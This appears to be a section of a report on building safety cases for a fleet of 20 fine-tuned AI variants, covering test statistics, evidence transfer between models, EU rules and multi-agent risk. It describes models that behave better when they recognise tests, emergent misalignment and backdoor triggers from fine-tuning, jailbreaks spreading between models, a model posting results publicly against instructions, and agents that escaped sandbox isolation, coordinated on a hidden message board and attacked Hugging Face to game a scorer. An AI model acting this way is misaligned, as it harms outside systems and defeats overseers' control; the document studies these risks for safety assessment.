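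Whether an assessor considers the type of error makes a large difference after a single mistake. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a very strict claim, and then makes one error. An assessor who ignores the type of error would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore that confidence, while one who considers it would need about 10 trillion. If the assessor has evidence only for a minimum overall error rate, and not for a minimum rate of each type, no finite number of correct decisions is enough. She could then have believed that a safe monitor never makes this particular mistake, in which case one example would show that the monitor is unsafe.

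Salako and Muhammad's reliability targets are illustrative, and the result concerns the most sceptical belief that the evidence permits. It still gives developers reason to take an easy precaution and record the type of every failure, along with the variant and software version involved. If some records are missing, the assessor can stay conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest value. The invented fleet's monitor can fail in the same two ways, by blocking harmless work or by letting a harmful action through.

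### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for predicting large-scale behaviour from small tests. If it works, it would make most of this testing unnecessary. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that a single attempt produces the behaviour being tested for. When a model refuses, an ordinary test records only the refusal, but the elicitation probability also measures how likely the model was to comply.

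Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include prompts with even higher ones. To predict how high, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability, P, into a score, −log(−log P). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line to a fraction of one in n forecasts the highest score among n prompts. The straight-line fit relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a big sample tend to behave, and on an assumption about which of the theory's three standard patterns applies.

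For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst in 10,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4 as the number of prompts grew a hundredfold. If the line holds, each further hundredfold increase halves it again, so the worst prompt in a million would produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100 million once in ten. A developer could forecast this even if the model had refused every time in the test.

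Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with prompts asking how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

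They also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts, each tried once, would produce a specified harmful answer. This is closer to what an all-models claim needs. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average (measured on a logarithmic scale). For example, a forecast could be 1% when the true risk is 20%.

In another experiment, which resembles a fleet more closely, Jones and colleagues gave one model up to 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on the questions a developer most needs to forecast, those where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. Jones and colleagues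 caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended tasks.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. At that ratio, 20,000 test prompts would cover the fleet's 20 million tasks a year, while the rule of three requires 6 billion. However, the forecast is a best estimate, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound with a stated confidence. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges for the forecast to future work.

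The elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. Most of the experiments used the probability of one exact sentence, which can be calculated from a single run of the model. An agent can cause harm through countless different sequences of actions, so the developer would have to run each task many times. With 500 runs per task, the developer would rarely see behaviour that occurs much less often than once in 500, but the fleet's limit is an average of one failure in two billion. For now, the method is better suited to choosing which variants to test further than to proving that the fleet meets its limit.

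### Models that recognise tests

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new purposes for a model. The rule of three and conservative Bayesian inference, as applied here, also depend on tests that represent how a model is used.

A model that can recognise a test breaks this assumption, even if every test prompt is a perfect copy of a real one, because its behaviour then depends on whether it detects a test. Clues include fake company names and tools that do not quite work. Models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects one, its failure rate in testing is weak evidence of its failure rate in use.

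If the base model recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves well on all of those, at most 6 million of the 6 billion tasks are informative, and the 95% bound rises to ten severe outcomes a year. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about how it behaves when it is not being tested.

More testing of the same kind cannot remove this doubt. An assessor might give a 2% probability to the base model recognising tests and being unsafe in use, and split the remaining 98% equally between the fleet being very safe and very unsafe. After 6 billion tasks without a failure, she can rule out an unsafe model that does not recognise tests. But the 2% rises to nearly 4%, because a model that recognises tests would also have passed.

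The ability to recognise tests probably comes from the base model, so all 20 variants are likely to have it. Dividing the tests among the variants does not protect against this, because the ability can invalidate the results for all of them. The claim that the models behave the same way in tests as in use is therefore shared across the variants, and it needs evidence other than the number of tests passed.

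Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a way to keep test prompts representative. This is easier for a single question than for an agent's task, where the developer also has to imitate the websites, files and people the agent deals with. Counting failures in real use avoids the need for disguise, but it exposes the public to the risk while the evidence accumulates. It is also slow, because a full year without a severe outcome would show with 95% confidence only that the fleet causes no more than three a year on average, which is 300 times its limit.

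## When evidence about one model counts for another

Directly testing the invented fleet takes billions of tasks, so its developer will want to assess the base model thoroughly and carry the result over to the variants. The argument for doing that runs as follows:

- Starting point: model A is safe enough for a stated use.
- List: model B differs from A only in certain listed ways.
- Difference claim: none of the listed differences, alone or together, makes B less safe.
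- Conclusion: B is safe enough for the same use.

Model A's own safety case supports the starting point, but only if it is still in force. Training logs, configuration files and records of permitted tools support the list of changes. A developer that made both models can compile these records, but a customer who fine-tuned a model through a supplier's service may not know everything that changed.

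The difference claim is usually the hardest to support, because it requires explaining what each difference does and how the differences interact. Suppose a variant gains permission to send email, and its operator also tells it not to bother staff with questions. Either change might be harmless alone, but together they let the variant send a damaging message before anyone has seen it.

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the starting point, 98% sure of the list and 98% sure of the difference claim. These doubts add up to 9%, so the assessor's confidence in B could be as low as 91%. Without evidence about B itself, this argument cannot make B more trustworthy than A. Any mistake in A's case also carries over to every model compared with it.

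Testing can support a difference claim about common misbehaviour. If A misbehaves on one task in 1,000, testing each model on about 26,000 tasks gives a 90% chance of detecting that B's rate is twice as high, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a severe outcome that happens once in two billion tasks, the same comparison takes about 51 billion tasks on each model. A difference claim about severe outcomes therefore has to rest on reasoning, or on more common behaviour that the developer can show is a good predictor of the severe outcomes.

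### Approving a design once

Aviation regulators routinely reuse evidence about a design when they approve individual aircraft. In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations separates approval of a design from approval of each aircraft. The manufacturer shows the FAA that the design meets the airworthiness standards, and the FAA issues a type certificate. Each aircraft then receives an airworthiness certificate if it conforms to that design and is in a condition for safe operation.

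A manufacturer that changes an aircraft's design can apply to amend the type certificate. It then concentrates on showing that the changed parts, and whatever they affect, meet the standards. If the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

Boeing used an amended certificate for the 737 MAX, a version of a plane that entered service in the 1960s. The new model's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not know. The software also acted on readings from a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The list of differences from earlier models included MCAS, but regulators had assessed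 a weaker version of it.

In Britain's generic design assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators can examine a reactor design before anyone has decided where to build it. The designer assumes a generic site, with stated limits on conditions such as earthquakes, flooding and air temperature. If the nuclear regulator accepts the design, it issues a design acceptance confirmation, which lasts ten years but doesn't permit construction. A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a site licence, and it must show that the real site falls within the assumed limits or explain how it will deal with the difference.

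### What conformity means for a model

An AI developer can check in seconds that two copies of a model's weights are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short codes that almost certainly differ if the files differ by even one bit. The developer should hash the weights as the servers load them, because running the same file at lower numerical precision can change the model's answers.

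The hash does not cover an instance's system prompt, tools, monitor or users. The British approach is therefore more useful for models, because manufacturing a copy is trivial but the setting varies enormously. A safety case could describe a generic deployment by specifying the permitted tools, the approved versions of the monitor, the kinds of user and the maximum number of tasks. Any instance within those limits would conform. The developer would need a separate difference claim for any instance outside them, such as the variant that controls equipment for power companies.

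### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two products with the same weights. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners that defend critical software. Fable 5 is generally available and has extra classifiers, which are programs that look for attempts to distil the model, work on building frontier AI, and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

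When a classifier flags a request in the web, desktop or mobile apps, the request goes instead to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at release. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

| Claim about Mythos 5 | Does it carry over to Fable 5? |
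|---|---|
| The weights contain strong cyber skills | Yes, because the weights are identical |
| It resists hidden instructions in the material it reads | Largely, since the extra classifiers should not make it easier to hijack |
| Attackers are unlikely to get cyber help from it | Not by the same argument, which relies on vetted users for Mythos 5 and on classifiers for Fable 5 |
| The risk from its own misaligned actions is low | Only after a fresh look, because many more people use Fable 5, in more settings |

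Anthropic makes one of these transfers explicitly, reporting resistance to malicious attacks for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5". It is more careful about misalignment. It still rates the overall risk as low, but says Fable 5's general release creates new pathways to harm. These pathways arise without any change to the weights, and those covered in its risk update include undermining both research at other AI developers and decisions within major governments.

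Evidence transfers even less well from Fable 5 to Mythos 5. Proof that Fable 5's classifiers stop attackers is not evidence that a product without them is safe, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Some safety properties come from the system prompt rather than the weights. Anthropic found that one of its models had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and says it largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A hospital that uses the same weights through the API with its own system prompt cannot assume it has the fix.

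Conformity can also end quickly. Anthropic published the system card on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had changed how the safeguard on frontier AI development worked and revised several sections of the card to match. The fallback to the latest Opus model is a subtler problem, because releasing a new Opus changes some of the answers Fable 5's users receive even if Fable 5 itself doesn't change. A safety case for Fable 5 should therefore include the fallback model and specify its version.

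### Small changes in training, large changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Its rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

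Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards. After Qi and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, its harmful response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. In the version that *Nature* published in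 2026, the rate was as high as 50% for some models.

When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. The code was just as flawed, so a reviewer looking only at the code could not have told the harmful data set from the harmless one. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. A developer comparing that version with the original would see little difference unless the tests included the phrase.

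These experiments used models that are now old, and the 20% figure comes from questions picked to show the effect. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. Newer training methods may also preserve safety better. But the experiments show that a developer can't assume a fine-tuned variant is as safe as its base just because it was trained on only a few thousand examples about one trade. The developer has to test the variant itself, including on subjects unrelated to the new training.

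### The European rule for similar models

Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code allows a kind of difference claim, in which a developer treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control.

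The full text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets three conditions for a safe reference model:

- Either it was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
- The developer has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
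- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of capability relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
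- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons, but the Code gives no figure for it.

If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to arrange independent evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the update that the AI Office otherwise expects every six months for a company's most capable models. The developer must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet their conditions.

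The conditions can miss a variant whose refusals have broken down, because the benchmarks measure what a model can do and such a variant could score the same as its base. Only the last condition would catch it, and only if the difference is known. A developer who relies on the rule after fine-tuning should therefore test tendencies as thoroughly as capabilities. The exemption for older models is another weakness, because it lets a model serve as a reference without having been through the Code's own assessment.

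Whether a model qualifies under the rule can depend on its deployment setting. Fable 5, for example, has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 and more safeguards, but its general release brought new pathways to harm. Those pathways might count as materially different, in which case Fable 5 would not qualify for that risk.

In the Code's glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, but in a comparison it means a single version. The developer of the invented fleet could therefore compare each variant with the base and find no material increase in risk from any of them, while the total risk grew with every variant it released. Passing 20 comparisons would support an each-model claim but not an all-models claim.

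If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete all the work it skipped. That may be reasonable for a single model, but in the hypothetical fleet, all 20 variants would lose their reference on the same day, and they would perform ten million tasks in those six months.

There is little evidence of how the rule works in practice. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the public may never learn which models developers use the rule for, since developers are exempt from publishing a summary for those models. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories to the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. The signatories have formed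 a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office. The taskforce may contribute to guidance documents, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a section on the rule.

### Reusing a clean record in a new setting

The European rule classifies a model as either similar or not. Engineers often treat old evidence the same way, reusing all of it or none. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose giving old evidence partial credit. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer.

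The method extends conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable prior consistent with what an assessor is willing to defend. Here she makes three statements:

- She is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one winter driving scenario in 10,000.
- She is 80% sure of the same for summer.
- She is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter.

In the example, the assumption that the car does "no worse" in summer than in winter rests on a count of difficult scenarios, which make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving. For a target of at most one failure per 1,000 summer scenarios, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

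They also report that 200 clean summer scenarios give at least 84.4% confidence in the summer claim, rising to 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well. Both figures look too high. The following prior satisfies all three of the assessor's statements:

| Share of belief | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Certain to fail | 1 in 10,000 |
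| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

With this prior, Bayes' rule gives 82.7% confidence from the summer scenarios alone and 84.7% with the winter ones added. The assessor's statements allow this prior, so the guaranteed minimum confidence cannot be higher than these figures. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones here, which is a similar rate, but the guarantee is weaker.

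Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that the benefit of more winter evidence levels off, but with the prior in the table it eventually reverses. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, confidence in the summer claim falls to about 76%, lower than with no winter evidence. The long clean record makes it more likely that the car never fails in winter, and this prior links never failing in winter with being unsafe in summer. The prior is contrived, but an assessor who has made only those three statements has not ruled it out. She could rule it out by defending a further claim, such as that a car that does very well in winter will also do well in summer.

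The method also assumes that the system stays the same and only its surroundings change. It could apply when a model with identical weights is deployed to a new group of users, if the developer can show that risky requests are no more common among them than among existing users. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work, so the method does not yet cover fine-tuned variants.

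### Ten small steps

Developers often modify a model that has already been modified. Suppose a developer makes ten successive changes to a variant, and each is 98% likely to be harmless. If the changes are independent, the chance that all ten are harmless is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Even if they are not independent, the chance is at least 80%.

If the developer makes each of the 20 variants directly from the base, a claim about any one variant depends on one difference claim. If the developer makes each variant from the previous one, a claim about the twentieth depends on 20 difference claims, which have a 67% chance of all being true if they are independent. The arrangement does not matter for an all-models claim, which needs all 20 difference claims to be true either way.

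A chain can also fail when every reviewer is careful, because "no material increase" allows small increases. If each of ten steps raises the risk by 10%, the final risk is 2.6 times the original. A variant that began at its 0.05% share of the fleet's limit would end at 0.13%.

For example, American regulators can clear a medical device because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared in the same way. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one artificial hip back through decades of such comparisons. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the hip in 2010 after it failed in too many patients.

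The European Code may limit such chains for AI models. It describes the exempted duties as parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model that used the exemptions cannot serve as a reference for another, although no clause explicitly forbids this.

Gradual drift is much easier to detect if a developer compares each new model with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the original misbehaves on one task in 1,000, the developer needs to test each model on about 1.8 million tasks to reliably detect a single 10% increase in that rate. After ten such increases, testing the original and the latest model on about 12,000 tasks each is enough to detect the difference.

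## Risks that appear only when many models run together

Even if the developer of the invented fleet has proved an each-model claim for all 20 variants, those claims leave out two things that affect the fleet's risk. The developer will probably react when one model does something alarming, which can make the fleet safer than one would expect from the separate figures. The models may also influence one another, which can make the fleet far more dangerous.

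### Withdrawing the fleet after the first attempt

Clymer and colleagues split the risk from models acting alone into two probabilities. The first is the probability that at least one model makes a competent attempt at a catastrophe during the deployment window. The second is the probability that, if any model does, an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. The earlier formula s/(s + c) gives the second probability if attempts are independent, the developer withdraws the whole fleet after the first attempt it catches, and it redeploys the fleet only after reviewers approve the safety case again.

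The formula is the sum of a series. If s, the chance of success, is 1% and c, the chance of detection, is 49%, the other 50% of attempts fail unnoticed. The first attempt adds 1% to the chance of a catastrophe. The second also succeeds 1% of the time, but it happens only if the first failed unnoticed, so it adds 0.5%. The third adds 0.25%, and so on:

s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s/(s + c)

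The total chance of a success never exceeds 2%, however many attempts the models would have made. If the developer did not respond, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Even 2% is twice the fleet's limit, but the developer could still meet the limit by showing that the chance of any competent attempt during the year is at most 50%. Clymer and colleagues suggest that an early step, such as sending a request to a protein sequencing lab, could count as a competent attempt. The developer would then argue that isolation or monitoring stops its models from taking such a step.

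The 2% figure depends on several assumptions. This table shows what happens when one of them fails.

| What goes wrong | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| 20 attempts come at once, before anyone can react | 18% |
| Ten more attempts come between the first detection and the shutdown | 11% |
| Staff withdraw the fleet after only one in ten of the attempts they catch | 17% |
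| Each unnoticed failure doubles the next attempt's chance of success, up to 50%, while the chance of failing unnoticed stays at 50% | 7.6% |

For this calculation, an attempt counts as caught only if the developer then shuts the fleet down, so an alarm doesn't count if staff keep the fleet running. Learning is also a bigger problem when the models in a fleet can exchange information, because they can all learn from one model's failure.

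Withdrawing the fleet can cause harm. Clymer and colleagues imagine hospitals, power grids and food suppliers depending on AI systems that threaten to stop working unless the developer helps them escape. Even without a threat, a developer might hesitate to switch off the variant that controls equipment for power companies. A safety case that relies on withdrawal therefore needs evidence that customers can manage without the models until reviewers approve them again.

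OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a response that seems to have worked for a single model. During limited internal use, a model built for very long tasks behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had not revealed. For example, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

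The model had already published results on a harmless method for training a small language model faster, and the pause could not undo that. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already copied the method, and Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, later built on it.

### What a group can do that one model cannot

Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer assess the risk from models acting together by identifying harmful strategies that are easier for a group than for a single model, estimating whether its models could carry them out, and predicting whether they would.

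Many models running together could cause harm in ways that a single model could not. For example, they could all attack at the same moment, so that one attack succeeds before the developer can respond. They could all stop working in places that depend on them. They could also pool what they know, perhaps enough to develop a biological weapon that none of them could develop alone.

Estimating a group's abilities is harder than testing one model. A developer can train one model to try its hardest to cause harm in a mock environment, but Clymer and colleagues expect this to be difficult with a thousand models that have to coordinate. The developer also can't test every possible group, because 20 variants can form more than a million groups of two or more.

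Clymer and colleagues suggest two indirect measurements. Many joint strategies need a lot of illicit communication, so the developer could estimate how many illicit messages would get past its monitoring. It could also measure how the quality of joint work changes as a group grows from 10 models to 100 and then 1,000. The models might deliberately do worse in larger groups, but Clymer and colleagues think checking a random sample of their outputs would reveal the most blatant cases.

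Tests on small groups of agents can be badly misleading. Suppose a harmful project requires three discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one.

| Number of agents | Chance that any single agent makes all three discoveries | Chance that the agents make all three between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in a million | One in a million |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
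| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% |

A developer who tested ten agents together would almost certainly see nothing wrong. With 1,000 agents, the each-model and all-models claims would both hold at a 1% limit, because it is very unlikely that any of them would complete the project alone. But the fault-tolerant claim, which also covers harm that several models cause together, would be false if the agents could share their discoveries. Real agents would waste some effort on duplicated work and disagreements, so the risk would probably rise more slowly as agents are added.

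Many models may misbehave together because they have been pretending to be aligned while waiting for an opportunity. Clymer and colleagues think the developer could in principle rule this out by examining a sample of individual models. Sampling before release is less useful against harmful instructions or ideas that spread among the models later, because these can change models that had passed every test.

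### Harmful instructions that spread

Clymer and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a jailbroken model tried to pass the same jailbreak on to other models. Such jailbreaks could spread exponentially through a fleet, like a computer virus.

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. A simple version for a fleet is:

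R = messages each model sends per hour × chance that a message takes hold × hours before the developer isolates the model

Let R be the average number of other models that each compromised model goes on to compromise. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one model reaches 1/(1 − R) models on average and then dies out. For example, if each compromised model sends four messages an hour, 10% of them compromise the recipient, and the developer isolates the model after two hours, R is 0.8 and the average outbreak reaches five models. If isolation takes five hours, R is 2, and the outbreak could reach most of the fleet.

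Clymer and colleagues list four claims that a developer could make against this danger:

- Users cannot refine a jailbreak by trying it repeatedly, so few outbreaks start.
- The models have different weaknesses, so a message that works on one often fails on another.
- The developer monitors and restricts communication between models.
- The developer can isolate compromised models before they cause a catastrophe.

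It is hard to argue that variants of one base model have different weaknesses. Isolation also depends on noticing the problem. The most dangerous instructions leave a model behaving normally for a while, because it can then pass them on for longer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit specified flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' part in the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

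OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox (a closed computing environment). About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

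The isolation failed because agents in separate sandboxes all got software packages from the same internal system. That system did not keep its users' activity apart, so one agent could leave messages there for others. OpenAI's technical report shows that this had begun two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
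| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents using the package service as a message board, but advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brings the service down; OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator-level control of it and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
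| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version of the research model, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down |

Many of the agents had the same reason to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

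Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them soon joined it. No outsider had planted a jailbreak. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

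Some agents also acted as coordinators. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from the same coordinator. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the incident, had misled them.

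### A warning without a withdrawal

The incident shows that a real response can depart far from the policy of withdrawing every model after the first attempt. The evaluation continued even after the June alert showed that agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

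After the outage in July, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some of its weaknesses. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much communication between agents mattered. The replacement service started without the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board. Deleting the messages could not erase anything the model had learned from that training, so its later attempts were probably not independent of the earlier ones.

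The version found on 29 July raises a more basic difficulty, because a developer can withdraw a whole fleet only if it knows where every copy and derived model is running.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but a pause within an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the July message board before most of the agents had joined it.

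### What a test of one agent could not have shown

A test that runs one agent in isolation can measure how often the agent breaks the rules when its task is impossible, but not how it responds to messages from other agents or what hundreds of agents could achieve by sharing discoveries. An agent might behave safely enough in such a test and still join an attack when other agents invite it to.

A developer could partly fill this gap with little effort by giving one agent invented messages from other agents and observing whether it follows them. This would test whether the agent would join a harmful project, but not how much a group of agents could accomplish. OpenAI plans to expand its training and evaluations for interactions between agents, including their resistance to manipulation through unverified channels.

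OpenAI trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply. Counting unauthorised messages may therefore not be enough.

A planned test of a group could use measurements like those in METR's investigation, such as how many agents find a shared channel, how quickly they join a harmful project and who directs the work. Running the same number of agents in strict isolation would show how much the communication added. The developer would need to repeat the comparison with groups of several sizes, since a result for ten agents may reveal little about a thousand.

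Testing whether a group of agents would attack jointly takes many agents, because 1,000 agents that communicate provide one trial of the group, not 1,000 independent trials. By the rule of three, a developer who wanted 95% confidence that no more than one run in 100 ends in a joint attack would need 300 runs without one. With 1,000 agents in each run, that would take 300,000 agents. Ordinary tests have the same problem if agents secretly share answers, because their results are then not independent evidence.

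We cannot infer from the incident how likely a joint attack is in a deployed fleet, because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and concern individual runs, so we do not know how well the safeguards would work against a group of models.

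The developer of the invented fleet would need separate evidence for any claim that its variants cannot influence one another. It could start by listing every service, file store and customer document that more than one variant can reach, including the monitor they share. It could then have one variant leave a harmless marker and check whether the others can find it. METR notes that people have reported similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so this check is worth doing even for a fleet in ordinary use.

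## Putting the argument together: shared, model-specific and fleet-wide claims

Writing a separate safety case for each of the 20 variants would be slow. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4 took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report covering nine routes to catastrophic harm (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). Twenty such analyses, done one after another, would take ten years, and most of the work would repeat the same arguments about the same base model. The separate cases would also not cover what the variants might do together.

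The developer can instead write one case with three layers. Shared claims cover what all variants have in common, such as the base model, the monitor and the company's security. Difference claims cover how each variant differs from the base. Fleet-wide claims cover the total risk, the response to a failure and how variants can affect one another.

### One case for 20 variants

The top claim, which is the fault-tolerant claim, is that the fleet has at most a 1% chance of causing the severe outcome during the one-year deployment window, whether through one variant or several together. Attached notes would define the severe outcome, identify each variant by the hash of its weights and its configuration, and list the permitted tools, the kinds of customer and the limit of 20 million tasks.

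Fourteen kinds of subclaim support it. The table lists the two difference claims once, but the developer must argue for them separately for each variant.

| Layer | Claim | Evidence |
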